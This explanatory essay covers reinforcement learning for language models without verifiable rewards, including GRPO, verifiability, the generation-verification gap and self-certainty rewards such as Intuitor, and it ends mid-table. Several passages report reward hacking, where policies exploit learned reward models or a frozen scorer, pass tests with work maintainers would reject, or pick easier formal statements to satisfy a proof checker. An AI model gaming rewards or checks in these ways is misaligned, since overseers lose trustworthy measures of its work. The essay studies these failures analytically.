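# Reinforcement learning without verifiable rewards: the case for it and the risks of rewarding a model's own confidence

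## Verifiable rewards and the tasks that lack them

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already write. A model starts as a *base model*, which is trained on a very large body of web pages, books and code and has learned only to continue text. Developers usually then train it on example conversations to produce an *instruction-tuned* model, which answers a question where a base model might continue with more questions.

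Reinforcement learning can start from a base model or an instruction-tuned one, and the choice affects the results. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, gave chat-style prompts to the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It scored 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and much of its output was repetitive nonsense. After reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, it scored 74.7%. Much of that gain must come from learning to answer in the expected form, since the model can hardly have learned arithmetic from scratch. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, trained an instruction-tuned model so that their gains would reflect reasoning and not formatting.

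The common forms of late training differ in where the score for a model's responses comes from. Supervised fine-tuning uses no score, and the model learns by copying examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, uses a program instead of the second model to score responses. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, that fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste and RLVR teaches judgement. But much of what people want from a language model has no program to score it, so researchers have proposed other rewards, including the model's own confidence. How well these substitutes work depends on how the training uses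 the reward.

### From a reward to an update

The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. A *rollout* is one complete response drawn from that distribution or, for a model that acts through tools, one complete episode of actions. The *reward* is the number a rollout receives. The *advantage* is how much better the rollout did than the policy usually does on that prompt, and learning depends on the advantage rather than the raw reward. A reward of 1 gives a large advantage on a prompt the model nearly always fails, but no advantage on one it always gets right.

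Estimating "usually" is the expensive part. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and takes the group's own average as the yardstick. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

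$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation.

Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that divides by $G - 1$ when it computes the standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5.) The training step then raises the probability of every token, or word-piece, in the first response and lowers it for the other three. Clipping limits how far any one step can move the policy. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, so a muddled line in a response that reaches the right answer is reinforced as much as a good line.

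If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. They prove more generally that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the strength of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. This is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are right, so the update is strongest when the group is evenly split. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the group is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Using the solve rates of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 215,608 maths problems, they calculate that 59% of groups of four and 44% of groups of eight would be silent. About 11% of the problems would produce silent groups at any group size, because the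 model solved them in all or none of 64 tries.

The share of groups with zero advantage varies a good deal between actual runs. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which describes a model that rates image quality, reports a share of 15.75%. *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full, which requires more rollouts.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. This matters when the reward is not simply right or wrong. If a checker marks all four rollouts wrong, the policy does not change. But a graded score such as self-certainty, a measure of the model's own confidence, will nearly always differ slightly among the same four wrong answers, and GRPO makes those differences as large as the ones between right and wrong answers.

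Most versions of the training objective also charge the policy for drifting from where it began. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r\,] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before the reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets the price. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company's paper on its reasoning models, used 0.001 and moved the reference up to the latest policy every 400 steps. Many implementations set $\beta$ to zero and drop the penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). With a trustworthy reward that is a sensible saving. With a doubtful one it removes the only term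 in the objective that ties the model to its starting point.

### Entropy and pass@k

Training on rewards moves probability from some responses to others, and entropy is one of two measurements researchers use to track this shift. *Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. For a next-token distribution with probabilities $p_j$, it is $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, usually averaged over the tokens of a response. Two possible tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. A model with low entropy is confident but not necessarily correct. Low entropy also leaves GRPO with little to learn from, because rollouts from a very narrow policy are nearly identical and seldom mix right answers with wrong ones. Verma describes a training run on a search agent in which entropy collapsed at step 30.

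*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts is right. If each succeeds independently with probability $p$, it equals $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model with a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test scores 5% on pass@1 and 96% on pass@64. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large $k$ is closer to a measure of what the model can solve at all. If training raises pass@1 and leaves pass@64 flat, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it can't solve a wider range of problems.

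### Verifiable rewards and gold solutions

A *verifiable reward* is a reward computed by an automatic check of whether a response is correct. In *Tulu 3*, it is a function of the prompt and the response that returns a fixed positive number if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. A *gold solution* is a trusted reference answer to compare the response with.

In mathematics, the *Tulu 3* check compares the final number in a response to a GSM8K problem with the answer in the dataset. For code, DeepSeek-AI ran responses to competition problems against prepared test cases. For formal proof, the model writes in a language such as Lean or Isabelle, and a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both systems among the verifiers for RLVR. Such rewards have proved very effective. DeepSeek-AI rewarded a base model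 only for correctness and proper formatting, and the model's average score on AIME 2024, a demanding American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The proof checker needs only the statement to prove, not a gold solution. Similarly, anyone can check a filled Sudoku grid against the rules. He, Weir and colleagues build on this by having a language model write small programs that generate puzzles and check answers to them. They kept 418 of these environments. Training on them raised the score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, by 14% relative to the starting model, compared with 4% for training on solutions that a model had written without code or a verifier. But Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that in competition mathematics, checking a final answer without the answer key is almost as hard as working it out. Removing the gold solutions therefore removes the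 reward for competition problems but not for formal proofs.

Programs are attractive as judges mainly because they are harder to fool than learned ones. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing better at the task the reward stands for. DeepSeek-AI used no learned reward models in its reasoning training because it had seen policies exploit them at scale. In the last stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, which also trained for general helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI used the preference reward only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to hacking.

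Rewards computed by programs can also fail. In one run from Verma's book, which covers only such rewards, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists one remaining failure for RLVR, a response that passes the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting thin test coverage. This slightly understates the problem, because a check can also reject correct work, as the tests for large software projects often do.

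### Four ways to lack a verifiable reward

AI researcher Jason Wei argues in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check correlates closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Tasks can lack different properties, and the phrase "no verifiable reward" covers at least four situations.

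Sometimes **a right answer exists but nobody has it**, as with a new set of maths problems that has no answer key. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) study only tasks like this, which a label would settle if one were available. They expect labels to become scarcer as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields. These tasks are also convenient for research, because an experimenter can withhold an existing answer key during training and then use it to grade the model. Zhao and colleagues did this with MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers. Such experiments provide direct evidence about tasks with missing answers, but applying their results to essays or medicine requires further argument.

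In other tasks, **a check exists but is too slow or too expensive**. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 responses at a time before updating its model. If each check took ten minutes, a single machine would need 57 days to check one batch. The company said it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluations took a long time. Faster or parallel checking reduces this problem.

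Writing, advice and design tasks may have no single right answer, and competent judges may disagree about which responses are better. DeepSeek-AI found no dependable reward for such tasks, so it used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Others have a model score the response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The case for rewarding a model's confidence depends on confident answers being right more often, but it is hard to say what "right" would mean for a task like writing a eulogy.

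Finally, **a program can check only part of the long tasks** given to agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. In a coding task, the tests pass or fail, but nothing measures whether the code is clear or whether the agent removed a safeguard along the way. A partial check is easy to mistake for a complete one because it also returns a 1 or 0. Training then rewards only the part that is scored.

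### Four hard examples

If a model must simply reply "true" or "false" to an unsolved conjecture, nobody has an answer to check the reply against. If the conjecture is stated in Lean, the proof checker supplies a sound reward without a gold solution, but the model may never succeed. If every rollout fails, every reward is 0, and GRPO learns nothing even from a thousand attempts. The task is then verifiable but too hard for the current policy, which is different from all four problems. Some open problems avoid this because their solutions vary in quality. Wei's example is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. Each slightly smaller hexagon that still holds them scores higher, so a search such as Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly guesses and checks, can improve step by step.

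A medical treatment plan is hard to verify mainly because its results are slow to appear. Wei remarks that anyone can propose a novel diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Even after ten years, there would be no group to average over, because GRPO compares several rollouts for the same prompt and a patient can follow only one plan. Patients also differ in how they weigh a longer life against side effects, so judging a plan is partly a matter of better or worse rather than right or wrong. A developer could instead reward agreement with specialist guidelines, which would be quick and cheap to check but would not directly measure whether the patient benefits.

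Parts of an essay can be right or wrong even though no single version of the whole is correct. *Tulu 3* rewards responses for meeting constraints that a program can test, and a word limit is easy to test. The factual claims are also true or false, though Wei notes that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. But no one has a program that tests whether the argument is good.

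Tests of changes that span a whole code repository are the clearest example of a partial check. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects, runs tests that should start to pass once the issue is fixed and tests that passed before and must still pass, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who look after the code. METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and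 had no chance to revise after feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do. The result is still troubling for training, because a reward based on those tests would score the same unrevised attempts and give full marks to work that maintainers would reject.

The tests also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, drawn from problems that models often failed, in which at least 59.4% of the problems had tests that reject correct solutions. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, such errors occur because developers wrote the tests to validate one particular change, and a different but equally correct change can fail them. If a correct rollout fails such a test while others in its group pass, GRPO gives it a negative advantage, and the update makes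 it less likely.

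## The argument for training without gold solutions

Missing answer keys and unreliable tests leave developers with two options. They can build better checks, or they can find a reward that does not need a trusted answer. The case for the second option rests on five premises:

1. Gold solutions are costly, and they grow scarcer as tasks get harder.
2. Models are approaching or passing the people who would write them.
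3. Many valuable tasks will never have an automatic check.
4. Models hold knowledge that they do not reliably use.
5. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

The conclusion is that developers need rewards that don't require gold solutions, and that such rewards can work. Premises 1 to 3 concern the need, and premises 4 and 5 concern whether anything can meet it. Zhao and colleagues use premises 1 to 4 to justify *internal feedback*, a reward computed only from the model's own probabilities or answers. He, Zuo and colleagues start from premises 1, 2 and 5 but expect checks that run outside the model, such as compilers and proof assistants, to scale better than any signal from inside it. So a reader can accept most of the premises and still reject internal feedback.

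### Scarce answers and stronger models

Zhao and colleagues object to RLVR mainly because each subject needs its own preparation. Mathematics needs experts to write out solutions, and code needs thorough tests and somewhere to run them. He, Zuo and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as models improve, because better models need harder problems. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it always solves, and the answers to harder ones usually take more work to write.

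Premise 2 goes further, because more money doesn't help when nobody can write the answer. Zhao and colleagues have in mind future models whose abilities people will struggle to evaluate. Both groups cite Burns and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which OpenAI researchers trained strong models on labels from weaker ones to simulate people supervising superhuman AI. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton apply the point to human ratings as well. They argue that an agent that learns from ratings will not discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

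In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematics problems (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026, *The Industrialization of Noise*). Nobody could have supplied an answer key for those problems beforehand.

But people can often check work that they could not have produced. The alignment researcher Jan Leike gives an example in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A person who reads a large codebase will miss many subtle bugs, but if a second model points to a possible bug, the person can judge much more easily whether it is real. Models can also learn from imperfect labels. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, strong models usually outperformed the weak ones that had labelled their training data, though they did worse than they would have with correct labels. Human supervision therefore loses value gradually as models improve,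 and premise 2 does not establish that it becomes useless.

### Building more checks

The supply of automatic checks is also growing, which weakens premise 1 and part of premise 3. The 418 puzzle environments in *RESYN* show how a language model can add to that supply. He, Weir and colleagues started with about 100 keywords and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write eight environments for each, all with adjustable difficulty. A model then reviewed the code and questions, and environments that failed got one chance at revision. Finally, the researchers had the model attempt the puzzles and kept only the environments where its success rate fell as difficulty rose, which removed trivial and impossible tasks.

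In one of these environments, the policy has to find the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers. The checker computes the lowest total with a short, exact algorithm and compares it with the policy's answer. It can therefore produce gold solutions for any number of grids without human work. Training on the puzzles also raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 9.8% to 14.0% and on GSM8K from 82.3% to 91.4%, although the training set had no data specific to mathematics. If skills carry over in this way, a shortage of gold solutions in one subject matters less. The method provides little evidence about essays or advice, however, because He, Weir and colleagues removed topics unsuited to rule-based checking before they began.

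Checkers written by a model can reject correct responses. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that writing a specification has the usual difficulty of producing something, whereas applying one is a matter of judgement. Models that list the acceptable answers to a question leave some out without any sign that the list is incomplete. Having the same model sample further candidates and verify them in a single pass did not fix this. In training, a correct response missing from the list would score 0, just like a correct patch that fails an overly narrow test. The *RESYN* review reduces this risk by favouring programs that test a response against the rules of the puzzle over programs that match it to a stored answer.

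Proof checkers have spread even faster. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to put the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The agents produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days, and the work exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve. Nine days later the company released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a translation of a roughly 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Libraries like these let people state more problems in Lean, which widens what a proof checker can grade. Training has already used such grading on a large scale. According to Silver and Sutton, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and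 generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

Premise 2 does not undermine these checks either. A human grader might become a weaker verifier as the model improves, but He, Zuo and colleagues observe that a compiler does not.

A proof checker does not confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that an AI system can translate a written argument into Lean code that passes the check but means something different. One example is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, where the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still proves its own statement. But if a policy also does the translation, rewarding it for passing the check gives it an incentive to choose an easier statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians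 learning Lean, recommends a few tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

DeMillo and Lipton argue more broadly that mathematicians accept a theorem after reading, criticising and reusing it, and that large numbers of unread proofs use up the attention this takes. Even if every proof is valid, no checker scores whether a result is illuminating or worth reading. On that view, even mathematics is only partly verifiable, which supports premise 3.

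In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with code, where developers rarely have comprehensive tests for training agents, and the agents receive few rewards during long episodes. They still advise developers to obtain verifiable rewards first, for example by synthesising environments, or else to limit internal feedback to the early stages of training. Two of these researchers, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, co-wrote the paper that proposed self-certainty as a reward.

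### Learning from consequences

For tasks that no program can grade, Silver and Sutton propose rewarding an agent based on what happens after it acts. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. They call such rewards grounded. Grounded rewards also include reports from people who have experienced the result, such as whether a cake tasted good. Silver and Sutton use the term "prejudgement" for an expert's approval of the recipe based only on reading it.

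Papers on internal feedback cite Silver and Sutton's essay for its account of the limits of human data, but the essay's remedy conflicts with rewarding a model's own confidence, because that reward has no grounding in the world. Silver and Sutton warn that without such grounding, even a sophisticated agent becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

Many grounded rewards also arrive slowly, and a single measurement rarely captures the whole goal. A lower resting heart rate, for example, is only one part of being fit. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine several measurements based on what the user asks for, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. That network would be another learned reward, vulnerable to the same hacking that led DeepSeek-AI to avoid learned rewards in its reasoning training. Premise 3 therefore holds in a narrower form.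 Many tasks have measurable consequences, but few of them yield a quick and complete score.

### Knowledge that a model does not use

Zhao and colleagues take their results as evidence that pretrained models have "richer latent behavioral priors" than researchers had recognised. They mean that a base model already has useful behaviours, such as working through a problem in steps, that do not appear in its usual responses. If so, training could bring them out without adding new information.

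In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) provide cleaner evidence of unused knowledge, because they controlled what the models had learned. They invented facts, for instance that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained models from four open families on paraphrases of them. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. Further training on unrelated facts then destroyed much of their ability to state the invented ones. Their ability to confirm them declined more slowly, so a model that fails to give an answer may still recognise it.

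A model's errors are not labelled as errors, so rewarding what it already prefers will strengthen confident mistakes as readily as confident correct answers. He, Zuo and colleagues conclude that internal rewards amplify existing preferences without adding knowledge. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and continued training, the models gave the new answer but judged both the old and new answers correct, so a reward based on those judgements would favour neither. Premise 4 may well be true, but whether a model can draw out its knowledge without also drawing out its errors has to be tested by experiment.

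### The generation-verification gap

Premise 5 combines two claims. The first is that a program can often check an answer with far less work than it takes to find one. He, Zuo and colleagues give the example of integration in calculus, where finding a formula can be hard but testing a proposed one takes only numerical evaluation at a few points. The second is that a model judges answers better than it writes them. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model writing a solution has to discover a consistent chain of deductions, while a model verifying one only has to check the chain, and that this difference provides reliable learning signals without external supervision. Rewarding a model's own verdicts requires the second claim, and if only the first is true, developers should write more checkers instead.

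Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned that claim into a quantity they could measure. Let $f$ be the model that generates responses and $J(f)$ its expected score, which is simply its accuracy when right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. A verifier $g$, which may be the same model, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a rating $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$. A function $w$ converts the rating into a weight, for instance 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Reweighting the generator gives a new distribution

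$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat{u}_g(x,y))$$

and the *generation-verification gap* is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f).$$

With a threshold, the gap is the accuracy gained by discarding responses that the verifier scores below it. When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap is roughly the accuracy that one round of training on the model's own verdicts could add.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and as a verifier it accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Of 100 responses, 24 right ones and 28 wrong ones survive. Accuracy rises to 24/52, or 46%, so the gap is 16 percentage points. In general, if the model is right with probability $p$ and accepts right answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, the gap is

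$$\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

The gap is positive only if $a$ exceeds $b$, and it is zero on questions the model always or never gets right. Requiring a positive gap is stricter than requiring the model to judge answers more accurately than it writes them. In this example, the generator is right 30% of the time. A verifier that rejected nearly everything at random would be right about 70% of the time, but its gap would be zero.

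Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 responses to each prompt from base models and having a model rate every response once. Their results for the Qwen-2 family, from Alibaba, show how much it depends on the task and on the size of the model:

| Model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
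| 7B | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 16.99 |

The Sudoku puzzles were four squares by four, and a few lines of code can check a solution. But the 7B model gained nothing from checking its own attempts, while the 72B model nearly tripled its accuracy. A model may therefore be unable to check its answers even when the task is easy to verify in principle. These models date from 2024, and current ones would surely do better. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly every method of verification.

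Song and colleagues reasoned that a model either has learned a piece of trivia or has not, so checking adds little. Davidson and colleagues' results with invented facts complicate that explanation, because their models passed through a stage of recognising facts they could not recall. The same pattern appeared when they asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models could neither state nor confirm figures that had very little coverage in the training data, could only confirm those with more coverage, and could do both for those with plenty. Davidson and colleagues also mainly supplied the wrong candidates themselves, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own wrong answers, which is harder because the model already finds those mistakes plausible. A reward computed from a model's verdict on its own rollouts resembles Song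 and colleagues' test.

Results on advanced mathematics are more encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to frontier problems and then judged their own steps, with human annotations as the reference. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This beats a verifier that approves every step, which would score the same as the share written correctly. But on problems where most steps were wrong, a verifier could also have beaten that score by rejecting every step.

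There is less evidence for creative work. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that the gap between producing and judging work should be especially wide there, since a writer must come up with something both good and new while a reader only has to recognise it. It adds that such judgement is approximate, so using it to select outputs raises expected quality without guaranteeing a better result. Expected quality rises only if the judge favours better work over worse, which is hard to confirm when readers disagree.

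In other tasks, checking is as hard as generating, or harder. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will. One reply to the essay adds that multiplying two large primes is easy, but telling whether a given large number is a product of two primes means factoring it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that language models in general acquire the ability to generate more readily than the ability to understand, the reverse of the usual human pattern. But its hypothesis compares models with people of similar generative skill, so a model could fit the hypothesis and still judge better than it writes.

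Other replies to the essay point out that a buyer can insist on evidence. Someone who wants a program that stops can ask for a proof that it does, and reject any proof that is too hard to follow. This works when the buyer can read the proof and the seller is not trying to deceive. Reinforcement learning makes the second condition harder to meet, because training moves the policy towards whatever the verifier accepts, including outputs it accepts by mistake.

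### Need and reliability

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a verifier used in training. Its acceptance of an answer must track whether the answer is correct, checking an answer must take far less work than producing one, and the verifier must stay accurate when a policy trains against it. The paper argues that only formal settings, such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games, have such verifiers, and that human raters, learned reward models and AI judges all become inaccurate under enough optimisation pressure. As evidence it cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023), in which optimising against a fixed reward model kept raising the measured reward while true quality peaked and then fell.

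How much an imperfect judge reduces the gain from training depends on whether its errors stay the same. In a simulation in the same paper, a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picked the best of 4,096 candidates and achieved about half the gain of a perfect judge, which would still be well worth having. But the simulation held the correlation fixed, and training does not, because each update changes the responses the judge has to assess.

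Song and colleagues observed something similar when they repeatedly generated, verified and retrained on GSM8K. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7B to 72B. Pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$, so the models became more consistent but lost some of the rarer solutions they could previously find. Song and colleagues suspect that the models failed to recognise unusual correct answers and settled on wrong ones. A gap measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how long the reward will stay useful.

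None of the first three premises is relevant to this problem. A shortage of gold solutions gives developers a reason to want another reward, but it does not make the model's confidence or its verdicts more accurate. The shortage also makes failure harder to notice, because the reward can keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall, and developers can detect the fall only by checking against trusted answers. Measuring accuracy takes far fewer answers than training does, so a developer who cannot afford thousands of gold solutions may still be able to pay for a hundred and keep them out of training.

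## Rewarding a model's own confidence

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A reward calculated from those probabilities takes almost no extra computation and needs no answer key, tests or judge. Researchers who use such a reward assume that a model is usually more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. But confidence can be defined in several ways, and the common measures sometimes rank the same two responses differently.

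### Four measures of confidence

Suppose the policy has written a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, and let $p_t$ be its distribution over the vocabulary $V$ just before token $t$. He, Zuo and colleagues list the rewards that different methods compute from these distributions. One is *token-level entropy*, averaged over the response, with a minus sign so that lower entropy earns more:

$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

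where $H(p_t)$ is the entropy of $p_t$. This reward measures how narrowly the model spreads its probability, and it reaches its maximum of zero when a single token has all the probability at every step.

*Self-certainty* is the average KL divergence between the uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely, and the model's distribution:

$$r_{\text{self-certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j \in V} \log\big(|V|\, p_t(j)\big)$$

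It measures how far the model is from giving every token the same probability. It is zero when all the probabilities are equal, and it has no upper limit.

*Sequence log-probability* uses only the tokens that the model actually wrote:

$$r_{\text{log-prob}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t)$$

The sum of a response's token log-probabilities measures how likely the model was to produce that exact response. Because every extra token lowers the sum, it favours short responses. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, scores −10.5, and one of 200 such tokens scores −21.1. Dividing by the number of tokens, $T$, removes that bias but lets the policy raise its average by adding easy, predictable text. When Zhao and colleagues tried both rewards, training on the sum quickly shortened responses, training on the average made them too long, and both hurt accuracy.

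*Probability disparity* is the average gap between the two most likely tokens. The method that uses it, RLSF, computes the gap only over the tokens of the final answer $a$:

$$r_{\text{disparity}} = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t \in a} \big(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\big)$$

where $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest probabilities. It measures how clearly the model prefers its answer to the nearest alternative.

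A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to make these measures disagree. With natural logarithms:

| Next-token distribution | Entropy | Self-certainty | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.17 | 2.08 | 0.96 |
| (0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 0.70 | 3.57 | 0 |

The second model's probability is split mainly between two tokens. Its entropy and gap both reflect that uncertainty, but its self-certainty is much higher. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so the two nearly impossible tokens dominate the average. It mostly measures how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the token the model writes next gets only 1/150,000 of the weight.

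*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when training raises self-certainty directly, each token's score before normalisation changes in proportion to its probability minus $1/|V|$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. In the second example, both leading tokens get the same upward push of about 0.25, so the other two become even less likely but the model still doesn't favour either leading token. The paper also proves that training on negative entropy, self-certainty or the length-normalised log-probability lowers the policy's entropy, at least in a simplified model with a separate parameter for every token in every context. These rewards can therefore all push the policy towards lower entropy, even when they rank individual responses differently.

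The usefulness of a confidence measure also depends on which tokens it covers. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pick the one correct solution from ten for each maths problem. Choosing the solution with the highest average probability on its final answer succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Choosing by perplexity over the whole solution, which gives the same ranking as length-normalised log-probability, succeeded only 2.1% of the time. However, other models had written these solutions, whereas a confidence reward scores the policy's own output.

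### Intuitor

Zhao and colleagues call their method Intuitor. It leaves GRPO as it is and replaces only the reward. One update has four steps:

1. The policy writes seven solutions to each of 128 maths problems.
2. The software computes the self-certainty of each solution from the policy's own probabilities.
3. GRPO turns the seven scores into advantages, exactly as it would with ones and zeros from an answer key.
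4. GRPO updates the policy as usual, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.005$.

The updated policy then writes and scores the next batch. (When Zhao and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the starting model as the scorer instead, the policy learned to exploit it.)

Suppose a group has four solutions with self-certainties of 18.2, 18.0, 17.9 and 17.9, and only the third is correct. The advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update makes the correct solution less likely and the wrong solution with the highest score more likely. Intuitor can raise accuracy only if correct solutions score higher than wrong ones in most groups.

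Zhao and colleagues argue that the reward could do more than narrow the choice of final answers. It covers every token, and a model can predict its next steps with more confidence after laying out its reasoning clearly, so it can raise its score by explaining more. The 3B model wrote longer solutions as training went on. Models trained on programming problems began to reason in plain language before writing code, though the reward did not explicitly require this.

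In the main experiments they trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. For comparison they ran GRPO with gold answers under the same settings. The results for the 3B model, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Before training | Gold answers | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
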